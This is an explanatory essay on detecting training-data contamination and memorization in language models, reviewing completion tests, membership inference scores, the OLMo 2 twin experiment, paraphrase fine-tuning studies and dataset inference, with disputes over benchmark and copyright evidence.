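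Evaluators can largely ignore the difference between memorized and extractable text when they only need to show that a model was trained on the text. If a model gives a benchmark's published solution a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and no comparable unseen solution gets above 10⁻²⁵, the model was almost certainly trained on the solution or a close copy, even though it would practically never generate it. It is far less certain that such weak memorization could raise the model's score.

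### False alarms in benchmark completion tests

Anand audited the completion test for benchmarks and found that its results depend heavily on how much of the question remains. Anand flagged every completion that reached the usual ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was flagged on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. For models outside the Qwen2.5 family, the rate for the longer endings was zero. Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of all flags came from endings of eight words or fewer.

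The AIME problems show how often the test is wrong. These are the rates for all seven models together:

| Prefix | Flagged by ROUGE-L | Flagged by exact match |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 8.6% |

Three of the models might have seen the AIME 2025 problems, but exact match with an 80% prefix still flagged 6.2% of the 2026 problems, and every model had at least one false alarm. That prefix often leaves only the usual "Find m+n" to predict. False alarm rates also vary by model, which the averages don't show. With a 60% prefix, ROUGE-L flagged 4 of the 60 AIME problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and none for several other models, so a tester can't use an error rate measured on a different model.

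Stock phrases were a minor cause of the MATH-500 flags. Before running the experiment, Anand predicted that comparing each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length would remove at least 30% of the flags, but it removed only 21%. Most short endings were predictable from the particular problem, for instance because the last words restated a quantity that the problem had already defined. Deleting boilerplate from a benchmark would therefore leave most of the false alarms in place.

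If models from other families complete a problem nearly as well as the model being tested, the problem's ending is probably just easy to guess. Anand therefore kept a flag only when those other models had a median ROUGE-L score below 0.5.

| Model | Share of MATH-500 | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All flags | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| | Flags kept | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
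| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | All flags | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| | Flags kept | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the total nearly triples as the prefix gets longer, while the share kept hardly changes. This is consistent with longer prefixes mostly adding easy guesses to a fairly constant amount of memorized text.

But comparing models can only detect text that one model has memorized and the others have not. MATH-500 has been public for years, and if several developers trained on the same problem, the comparison would discard a real case of memorization. A benchmark that every developer had trained on would look uncontaminated. The comparison would be nearly useless for books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek reproduced much the same books to much the same extent, with correlations of at least 0.90. Comparing models is therefore more useful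 as a supplement to unseen controls than as a replacement for them.

Anand recommends prefixes of at most 60%, endings of at least 15 words, and exact match over ROUGE-L. Wu and colleagues used exact match and a 60% prefix, so their finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 MATH-500 questions holds up well. The model completed none of the 130 problems from 2025 that they also tested, which puts the false-positive floor at 1/131, or about 4 problems in 500. Many MATH-500 endings are shorter than 15 words, and the newer problems are not fully comparable to those in MATH-500. But even a rate 20 times as high would explain only about 76 of the 273 completions.

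### Text that a model completes without having seen it

Some researchers have questioned whether even a long match proves that a text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 documents whose first 25 tokens led the model to reproduce the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models of different sizes from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

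The researchers searched the remaining data for a random sample of the sequences that the new model could still complete, and found a near-duplicate of every one, which explained the completions. When they instead deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the proportion still completed fell to about 1%. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

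Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates should count as training data, so a model that completes a text after training on a slightly different copy has still memorized it. Liu and colleagues would accept much of this. They report no case of the model producing a text without having seen something close to it or a recognizable pattern, and they mainly criticize defining training-set membership by exact overlap. Their 25-token suffixes are also half the usual minimum length for claiming extraction.

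The reply is convincing for evaluators, because a closely reworded copy of a benchmark item is contamination and a completion that results from one isn't a false alarm. It is less complete for copyright plaintiffs. A passage might have reached the training data through a book review or a fan site, and a completion test can't show that the developer copied the particular pirated file named in the complaint. Both groups could mistake the model's continuation of the Roman numerals for memorization, but matched controls would reveal the mistake, because the model would continue unseen patterns just as easily.

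Liu and colleagues' other experiment should worry evaluators more. They took texts that were too new for the models to have seen, including part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip, and created as many as 2,000 garbled versions of each. In some they replaced tokens at random, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. They trained existing models on the garbled versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce one of the original texts word for word from copies in which about half the tokens were wrong.

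A dishonest developer could do the same with a benchmark, and a completion test might well catch it even if an n-gram search of the training data missed it. Direct search is usually better evidence when it finds something, but that risk is a good reason to run behavioral tests even on models with public training data.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The clearest example of why controls matter is the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose headline figure of 85–90% of a book counts matches as short as five words. The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at half its length, keeping the order of events. They fine-tuned the models on other books to expand such summaries into full text, then had them expand the summaries of the book under test.

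Cooper, who also led the work on the conformal test, argues that the summaries could have supplied many of the matches. The researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model can rearrange the prompt's words. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book without repeating any five-word run from the summary.

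Cooper also points to 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model in which the measured share of the book was 20–51%, although no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

The researchers should have run the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained. Instead, they trained the models on synthetic stories and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale* as a control. GPT-4o still scored 19.4%, which they described as near-zero extraction. Cooper objects that this is inconsistent, because the same score in the main results would count as extracting nearly a fifth of a book. The 19.4% also isn't a false-positive rate, since GPT-4o may actually have memorized parts of the novel.

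The researchers don't seem to have published a separate reply. But a revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* addresses some of the objections, without citing Cooper. It breaks down the matched words by the length of the longest match they belong to:

| Length of match | Trained on Haruki Murakami, tested on other authors | Trained and tested on the same author |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
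| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

These figures largely support Cooper. The average score with other authors was 48.5% of a book, so matches of 50 words or more cover only around 3% of a typical book. The revised text still presents the 5.6% as evidence that the total doesn't come from short, generic matches. That is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table.

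For a few famous books, though, long matches alone cover much of the text. With GPT-4o, they cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. A plaintiff suing over one of these books has good evidence of memorization without the five-word measure.

The revision also adds two checks on false alarms. The researchers compared the test books with unrelated books and with the text generated for those unrelated books, and report that chance matches fall well below their results. These checks reasonably answer the objection about common phrases, but they can't answer the one about leaks, because the prompts for an unrelated book contain none of the test book's names or events.

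To check for leaks, they measured how closely each summary resembled its excerpt, and found almost no correlation between that resemblance and the length of the longest match the model produced. But Cooper was concerned about short matches, and a detailed summary could add dozens of five-word matches without lengthening the longest one.

A test on a new novel is still the obvious missing control, and it would be cheap. Cooper estimates that generating the text for 81 books with GPT-4o cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

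### The same checks applied to OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar weakness, because GPT-5 had the official fix for each task while it questioned the other models. OpenAI took more care than *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did, since it had a second model, acting as a judge, check the strong cases for leaked information. But it didn't report how often the judge makes mistakes. The judge also only decided whether GPT-5 had revealed too much, and a model can sometimes work out the rest of a fix from a fair hint. For instance, a programmer might easily add GPT-5.2's check for a missing password after a hint about a missing username.

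SWE-bench Pro is only a partial control. OpenAI found some contamination there too, so the comparison probably understates the difference between the two benchmarks. But SWE-bench Pro's tasks tend to need larger code changes, which are harder to reproduce in full whether or not a model has seen them.

Better controls are available, because programmers fix bugs in the same open-source projects every week. OpenAI could collect 99 fixes made after the tested models finished training, and give GPT-5 the official fix and the same 15 turns for each. GPT-5 could still adapt its questions, since it would have the same freedom with the controls. If the judge rated two of the 99 as strong cases, the false-positive floor would be (2 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 3%. OpenAI could then compare that with the share of strong cases among the benchmark's 500 tasks.

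## Judging whether a single text was in the training data

Completion tests detect only text that a model can reproduce, and most training text leaves a much fainter trace. Membership inference aims to detect that trace by giving each text a score that should be higher if the model trained on it.

A test for whether a single text was in the training data would help a novelist who can't get a model to reproduce their book with any prompt, or an evaluator who suspects that a model was trained on a particular benchmark problem. But these tests rarely work well enough to support an accusation, and much of the evidence that they do comes from poorly controlled experiments.

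### Scores based on token probabilities

Let ℓₜ be the log-probability that the model gives to token t of a text, with all the earlier tokens in place, and let T be the number of tokens. These are the main scores as Banaei and colleagues define them, with signs chosen so that a higher value always points toward membership:

| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | (1/T) × Σ ℓₜ | Length |
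| Loss over compressed length | Σ ℓₜ / size of the text after zlib compression | Repetition |
| Min-K% | Mean of the lowest K% of the values ℓₜ | Tokens that any model would predict |
| Min-K%++ | Mean of the lowest K% of the values (ℓₜ − μₜ) / σₜ | Positions where many tokens would fit |
| Reference ratio | (1/T) × Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ under a reference model) | The difficulty of the text itself |

Suppose a text has ten tokens. The model gives eight of them a probability of 90% and the other two, a rare surname and an odd adjective, only 1%. The average log-probability is −1.01. Min-K% with K = 20 averages only the two least likely tokens, so it is −4.61. If training on the text raises those two tokens to 10%, the average rises to −0.54 and Min-K% rises to −2.30. Min-K% changes much more because it leaves out the eight easy tokens, which provide almost no evidence of whether the model was trained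 on the text.

Using compressed length helps correct for repetitive text. Any model gives a high probability to a song with a long refrain, but the compression program zlib also shrinks the song to very few bytes, and dividing by that small number offsets much of the advantage.

Min-K%++ scores each token relative to the model's predictions at that position. μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. A probability of 1% is unremarkable for a character's surname, where hundreds of names would fit, but very low for the word after "United States of".

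The reference ratio compares the model being tested with another model that hasn't seen the text. If the reference model gives the two hard tokens a probability of 1% and the other tokens the same probabilities as the tested model, the ratio in the example is 0.46, which is exactly what training on the text added. A good reference model is hard to find because another company's model may have trained on the same text or may be worse at that kind of writing.

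### Picking the original among paraphrases

Many commercial services don't return the probabilities these scores require. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, built a test for copyrighted books that needs only text output. They took about 34 random passages from each book, had Anthropic's Claude 2.0 write three paraphrases of each, and asked the model under test to pick the original. Because models tend to favor certain answer positions, they asked each question in all 24 possible orders. A book's score is the share of correct answers. They compared this score with those of books published in 2023 or later, which the models should not have seen.

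Across five models, the test separated older bestsellers from the new books with an average AUC of 0.921. ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 picked the original passage about 73% of the time for the older books. Ten people who took the same test were right 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and did better on the new books than on the old. This is evidence that the original passages in the older books weren't easier to spot, although a model may detect differences that people miss.

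Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, applied the same idea to benchmarks. One of their questions concerns a news summary about a hotel chain "investing" £35 million and "revamping" two hotels. In one wrong option the chain is "spending" the money to "renovate" them. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | DE-COP | Data Contamination Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong options | Three paraphrases of the passage | Three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of these" |
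| Correction for favored positions | All 24 orders | The original goes only where the model rarely answers |
| Comparison with unseen text | Newer books | None in ordinary use |
| Result | A score for one book | An estimate of the share of items the model has seen |

To find the positions a model rarely chooses, Golchin and Surdeanu first give it a quiz that contains no originals. On 100 items from AG News, a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times, "none of these" 71 times, and B, C and D never. When the researchers put the originals in position B, GPT-4 chose B 88 times. Positions C and D gave 80 and 75, and the highest figure becomes the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate removes the answers that the position would have attracted anyway:

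lower estimate = (share choosing the original − share choosing that position without it) / (1 − share choosing that position without it)

If a model picks the original 87% of the time, and picks the same position 8% of the time when the original is absent, the lower estimate is (0.87 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about 86%.

Golchin and Surdeanu checked the method by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets. When half of the 100 quiz items came from those 1,000, the upper estimates were between 47% and 49%, close to the true 50% largely because missed items and false positives cancelled out. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 picked the original for 35 of the 50 items it had seen and 13 of the 50 it hadn't, which gives a total of 48 but a false-positive rate of 26%. In the other three cases, the false-positive rate was between 10% and 20%. The test may give a decent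 estimate for a whole benchmark, but it is a poor basis for accusing a developer of training on a particular item.

The results for GPT-4 need even more caution. The quiz estimates that GPT-4 had seen 95% of a sample from XSum, a set of news summaries, and 56–57% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's overlap search had put the HumanEval figure at about 25%. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the difference to contamination that the search missed. They may be right, since OpenAI's search was approximate. But GPT-4 also wrote the wrong options, so it may be able to pick out the original text without having seen it, either by detecting its own substitutions or because the original wording is more natural.

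DE-COP offers some support for this worry. The AUC for Claude 2.1 was 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases and 0.948 when Claude 2.0 did. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used a version of the quiz on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 in many languages, found that the apparent contamination of a single dataset varied greatly by language, and suggested that badly written alternatives might be the reason.

Evaluators who use the quiz should therefore copy DE-COP's comparison with unseen text. They could take 100 items published after the model was trained, write wrong options for them in the same way, and see how often the model picks the original.

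### Scoring imperfect continuations

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give partial credit to continuations that don't match a text exactly. They supply the first half of the text, sample 50 or 100 continuations, and calculate for each one

coverage = words of the real second half that fall in a shared run of at least L words / all words in the second half

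If a continuation shares one run of 8 words and another of 12 with a real second half of 100 words, the coverage is 20% for any L up to 8. The text's score can be the highest coverage among all the continuations, since even one close match is unlikely by chance.

On excerpts from books, n-gram coverage reached an AUC between 0.84 and 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5, and DE-COP did as well on two of them. On Wikipedia articles and fine-tuning data, DE-COP was close to guessing, while n-gram coverage usually did better. DE-COP also took 2.6 times as long with Meta's first Llama models.

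Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, hide single words that are hard to guess from the context, such as the name of a minor character, and ask the model to fill them in. They tested this on the hundred New York Times articles in Exhibit J, with a hundred CNN articles from 2023 as controls. By May 2024 the models no longer reproduced the Times articles exactly. Using words that ranked low among a small model's guesses, the researchers flagged 44 of the Times articles for GPT-4, but their precision figure implies that they also flagged about 24 of the CNN articles. A flag is therefore weak evidence that any one article was in the training data, even though OpenAI's models had allegedly recited the articles in the exhibit before.

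An outsider with the model's weights can also train a copy of the model to reconstruct the suspect texts, as Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. They give the copy the beginning of each text and reward continuations that resemble either the real ending or one of several decoys taken from other texts. If the model has a faint memory of the real ending, training should strengthen it, so texts that were in the original training data should become easier to reconstruct than texts that weren't. The decoys limit how much the copy can learn about the real ending from the reward itself.

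The researchers tested the method on a model that they had deliberately trained on AIME problems. The method reached an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.783 for Min-K%++. But the problems in the training data were from 2021 to 2024, and the problems outside it were all from 2025. When the researchers instead divided a set of olympiad problems at random, the method's AUC was 0.705, about the same as the ordinary reference ratio's 0.703.

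### When a test detects the date

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the training data. For commercial models, they usually treat old texts as members and texts newer than the model as non-members. But old and new texts differ in many other ways. New articles mention recent events and products, and older novels often have more formal prose. A test can separate the two groups by responding to these differences, without detecting whether the model trained on the texts.

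*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested classifiers that use only the texts and never query the model. These classifiers reliably separated members from non-members in the collections that researchers were using to evaluate membership tests, so the best published tests may have been extracting no membership information.

Hallinan and colleagues' own results depended heavily on the choice of texts. When the members were old Wikipedia articles and the non-members were new ones, n-gram coverage reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4. The AUC fell to 0.57 on a harder collection they built from old and new versions of the same articles. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because new versions can keep sentences that the model saw in the old ones.

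In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) compared random samples from the seen and unseen parts of the same dataset, using models with public training data so they didn't have to separate texts by date. For text from pretraining, the long first phase of training, the scores they tested performed close to guessing. Results for fine-tuning data varied widely. One score reached an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset, but no score got above 0.60 on another.

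In another test, the members came from one domain and the non-members from another. The AUC was high when the members came from the domain with more predictable text and low when they came from the other, so the scores mostly measured how predictable the domain was.

The same difficulty affects well-publicized accusations that a company trained on paywalled books. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) applied DE-COP to technical books from O'Reilly Media, comparing books published before a model's training cutoff with later ones. The AUC for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.82 on the non-public parts of the books and 0.64 on the public parts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended two years earlier, the AUC was just above 0.50.

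The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo makes the accusation more plausible, since a difference in style between older and newer books might have affected both models. But GPT-4o's training data would also contain more about the software described in the older books than about tools that appeared after its training, and that could help it identify an author's wording. GPT-4o was tested on only 24 books, so a few unusual titles could change its AUC considerably. The study makes it fair to ask OpenAI about its sources, but it is far from proving that GPT-4o trained on any particular book.

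A tester can quickly check whether the controls are properly matched by training a classifier to distinguish known members from known non-members without using the model being tested. If the classifier can tell them apart, the controls are poorly matched, and a high score for the suspect text may have nothing to do with training.

### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

Banaei and colleagues removed the problem by choosing at random which texts went into the training data. The Allen Institute for AI had released the data for OLMo 2 1B, along with copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Banaei's team started from the copy saved just before the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining and repeated that stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of it with documents of their own.

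The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real research papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, were similar in length, and were about equally difficult for the model before the experiment. One document from each pair, chosen at random, was added to the training data. The institute's own version of the model, trained on the original data without either document, served as the comparison.

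The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which one document was added to the training data exactly once. The researchers had already excluded any document that shared 40 or more consecutive words with that data. A single exposure raised a document's average log-probability by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner's, making each token about 2% more probable. The added document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real. But the difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average effect, so for most single documents a tester can't distinguish the effect of training from ordinary variation.

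How much a tester can detect depends mainly on the reference model:

| Score | Reference | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average loss | None | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Loss over compressed length | None | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Min-K% | None | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | None | 0.559 | 1.5% |
| Reference ratio | The copy saved before the experiment | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Reference ratio | A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
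| Reference ratio | The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Random flagging would catch 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so the scores without a reference are nearly useless at that rate. Few outsiders could afford to train even a near twin of a commercial model, so most testers should expect to catch fewer than 3.8% of members with the same score.

Dividing each document's ratio by its standard error, so that noisy documents count for less, raises the share of training documents caught from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raises it further, to 31.4%. This helps because research papers scored highest among the unseen documents, and a single threshold strict enough for papers is far too strict for forum posts. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5% of papers.

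The unseen papers scored high because the model had trained on other papers. Their average log-probability rose by 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 that an inserted paper gained over its partner. If a publisher's journal articles score high, the cause may be similar articles from elsewhere in the training data. Only a comparison with unseen articles from the same field can rule that out.

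The success with forum posts is mildly encouraging for evaluators, because many benchmark questions are also short and follow a fixed pattern. But formatting could be a problem. When the researchers inserted papers in LaTeX, the markup language used for mathematics, and tested the text extracted from PDFs, they measured only about a third of the effect. This result was exploratory and came from 271 pairs, but it suggests that evaluators should test mathematics problems in each common format.

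#### Repetition and post-training

Texts are much easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. In separate groups of papers that appeared several times, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. At a 1% false-positive rate, the researchers detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four copies, and 79% at eight. These rates are approximate, because each group with repeated copies had only about 100 pairs and the threshold depended on one or two unseen papers. Still, they suggest that famous novels and popular benchmarks should be easier to detect, since websites copy them many times.

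A document's effect on the model also fades as training continues. Documents from the first sixth of the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Later documents kept more of their effect, but it was smaller to begin with because the model makes smaller adjustments near the end of training. Early and late documents were therefore about equally detectable in the finished model.

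After the researchers put both models through the institute's full post-training procedure, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose slightly to 4.7%. By contrast, the chat version of Qwen3-14B completed far fewer MATH-500 questions than its base model. Further training may stop a model from reciting a text without removing the statistical trace, although the testers who found this trace could read token probabilities and had an equally post-trained twin for comparison.

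The experiment covers one small model and one stage of its training. Larger models often memorize more, so single exposures may be easier to detect in them. But no one has yet run a comparable experiment on a model the size of those in the lawsuits.

### What a flag is worth

In the twin experiment, members are 3.8 times as likely as non-members to be flagged by the plain reference ratio, so a flag raises a 10% chance of membership to only about 30%.

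A negative result is even weaker evidence. The test returns a negative for 96.2% of members and 99% of non-members, so a negative result only lowers the chance of membership from 10% to 9.7%. A developer can't use such a result to show that its model is uncontaminated.

At the same 10% starting point and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag becomes convincing only when the test catches far more members:

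| Test | Members caught | Chance that a flagged text is a member |
|---|---:|---:|
| Min-K%++, no reference | 1.5% | 14% |
| Reference ratio with the twin | 3.8% | 30% |
| The same, divided by its standard error | 8.8% | 49% |
| The same, with a threshold for each kind of document | 31.4% | 78% |
| Reference ratio, papers that appeared four times | 41% | 82% |
| Reference ratio, papers that appeared eight times | 79% | 90% |

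The starting probability matters just as much. If only 0.2% of the candidate texts are members, as might happen when someone screens a large archive, a flag from the plain reference ratio is right 0.8% of the time. A plaintiff with records showing that the developer downloaded the book starts far above 10% but has little need for the test. Membership inference on a single text is most useful between these extremes, for instance to decide which of several suspect texts justify a long extraction test or a request for the training data.

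Testers should state how likely they assumed it was, before running the test, that the text was in the training data, and what supports that assumption. They should also report the share of training texts the test catches at a strict threshold. *DE-COP* and the O'Reilly study don't include this figure in their headline results. An AUC alone is more informative about a whole collection than about a single text, because testers can pool many weak signals across a collection.

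### When the developer trained on a paraphrase

A developer might also train a model on a reworded version of a text. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) asked whether membership scores would still work as evidence in that case. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on either original documents from five sources or paraphrases that kept their meaning, then tested the models on the originals.

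| Source | Average AUC of eight scores, originals | Paraphrases | AUC of the reference ratio, originals | Paraphrases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research papers | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Hacker News | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Medical papers | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the reference ratio identified 12–20% of members when the model had trained on the originals, and 3–8% when it had trained on paraphrases. A classifier that used only the words of the documents performed close to chance throughout, so differences in date or style between members and non-members are unlikely to explain these results. When other language models graded answers about the material, the models trained on paraphrases did at least as well, on average, as those trained on the originals. This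 shows that they had learned the content, even though the scores were much worse at detecting this.

The table covers a low-compute method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the signal was stronger, and the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even with paraphrases. They also trained each model on the documents three times, so a single exposure during pretraining would probably leave a weaker signal. They conclude that membership inference alone isn't sufficient evidence in a copyright dispute.

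That conclusion seems right, though they assume a trial in which the judge can't see the training data, which is unusually hard on the plaintiff. American plaintiffs can often get access to that data during discovery, as the news publishers did with OpenAI's. A developer that paraphrased a library of books would first have had to copy them, and a plaintiff who found those copies wouldn't need a membership score.

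Evaluators have no such alternative, and paraphrasing is a problem for them even when nobody intends to hide anything. Developers train on large amounts of reworded and machine-written text, some of which restates benchmark problems. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, reworded items were enough to raise scores. An evaluator could test several paraphrases of a suspect problem along with the original and combine the results, which Ertan and colleagues suggest but haven't yet tried. The controls would need the same number of paraphrases, written in the same way.

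## Testing a whole benchmark at once

A benchmark's items can provide strong evidence together even when no single item does. In the OLMo 2 twin experiment, the plain reference ratio detected only 3.8% of single documents at a 1% false-positive rate, but combining the same scores across a set of 13 documents was usually enough to detect that the model had trained on the set. Tests that pool evidence this way need good controls or a good substitute for them, and most of their false alarms come from poor controls or substitutes.

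### Why weak signals add up

In that experiment, the effect of one exposure averaged 0.0221 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 between pairs. Averaging over n pairs leaves the expected effect unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309/√n. For 13 pairs that is 0.0086, so the effect is about 2.6 times the standard deviation. A test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power needs a ratio of about 2.49, so 13 pairs are just enough. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs at random from their results, the test detected the training in 81% of draws.

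| Reference model | Effect divided by its standard deviation | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---:|---:|
| The twin | 0.71 | 13 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.68 | 14 |
| The published copy saved before the experiment | 0.27 | 87 |

For an outsider testing a commercial model, 87 is the most realistic of these numbers, and even that applies only if the developer has published an earlier copy.

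All three numbers depend on the controls coming from the same kind of source as the suspect texts. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with unseen forum posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers more than 99.9% of the time. This happened because training on other papers had raised the unseen papers' scores far more than the forum posts'. More documents can't fix this, because averaging removes random variation but not systematic differences.

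The numbers also hold only if every suspect document was in the training data. If only a fifth of a benchmark leaked, the average effect is a fifth as large, and the test needs about 25 times as many items, or roughly 300 even with the twin as the reference.

### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search for controls by comparing a benchmark with reordered copies of itself. Many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file shouldn't assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that was may do so because it has learned which item follows which.

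The tester joins the items into one long text in their published order, computes its log-probability, then shuffles the items and repeats the calculation many times:

p-value = (shuffled orders with a higher log-probability + 1) / (all shuffled orders + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1%, and very strong evidence would take billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs less computation. They cut the file into about 50 blocks of neighboring items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the published version's log-probability. If the model hasn't seen the file, these differences should average zero. They check this with a t-test, a standard test of averages.

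To see how well the test works, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, repeating each benchmark between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. For the three that appeared ten times, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. In another experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four. Missing a single copy may not matter much, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores barely moved below about 10 copies, although their models were smaller.

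A bigger limitation is that the test works only if the model was trained on the items together and in order. It can't detect contamination from a web page that quotes one question with its answer, or from a shuffled or reworded copy of the benchmark.

The published order must also be arbitrary. MMLU has a separate file for each subject, and on 14 of them the test wrongly flagged either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical research. Numbered or duplicated items can cause such false alarms. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark creators to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did.

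They then tested four public models on seven other benchmarks, and only one of the 28 p-values was below 0.05. It was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. Even if all the benchmarks were clean, 28 tests would produce a p-value that low about 3% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence of contamination at best.

The method is of little use to most copyright plaintiffs. A novel's chapters have a natural order, and any competent model would assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one, even if it had never trained on the book.

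### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, compare the suspect texts with unseen ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The tester collects suspect texts and unseen texts from the same source, and divides each group in half.
2. On the first halves, the tester computes 52 membership scores for every text, including the average loss, Min-K% and several reference ratios. A linear model then learns which weights best separate the suspect texts from the unseen ones.
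3. The tester applies those weights to the second halves, which gives each text a single combined score.
4. A t-test checks whether the suspect texts look more like training data, on average, than the unseen ones. Maini and colleagues count a p-value below 10% as a detection.

The procedure fits new weights each time because no single score worked on every kind of text. It fits them on one half and tests on the other so that chance patterns in the first half don't count as evidence.

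Maini and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models and the Pile, the public text collection they were trained on. Each of the Pile's 20 parts comes with a held-out portion from the same source. With 1,000 texts per group, the method detected training on all 20 parts, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of them. The method raised no false alarms when the researchers compared held-out texts with each other.

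Few real disputes have such good controls. Maini and colleagues imagine an author who gives a neutral arbiter the published chapters of a book and some unpublished drafts. But an editor may have made the published chapters smoother and more predictable, which could make them look like training data even if the model had never seen them.

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed how easily dataset inference can produce a false positive. They collected posts by a single blogger, all newer than the Pile, and divided them at random into three groups. They trained a Pythia model on the first group, then used dataset inference to compare the second group with the third. Neither group was in the model's training data, yet the p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with ten or more.

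Zhao and colleagues blame small differences between the groups, since each post has its own topic and vocabulary. A classifier given only the text could barely separate the two groups (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59), so the usual check for mismatched controls might have missed the problem. The number of passages probably made it worse, because passages from the same post share a topic, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence. A plaintiff who cuts one book into a thousand passages runs the same risk.

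### Synthetic controls

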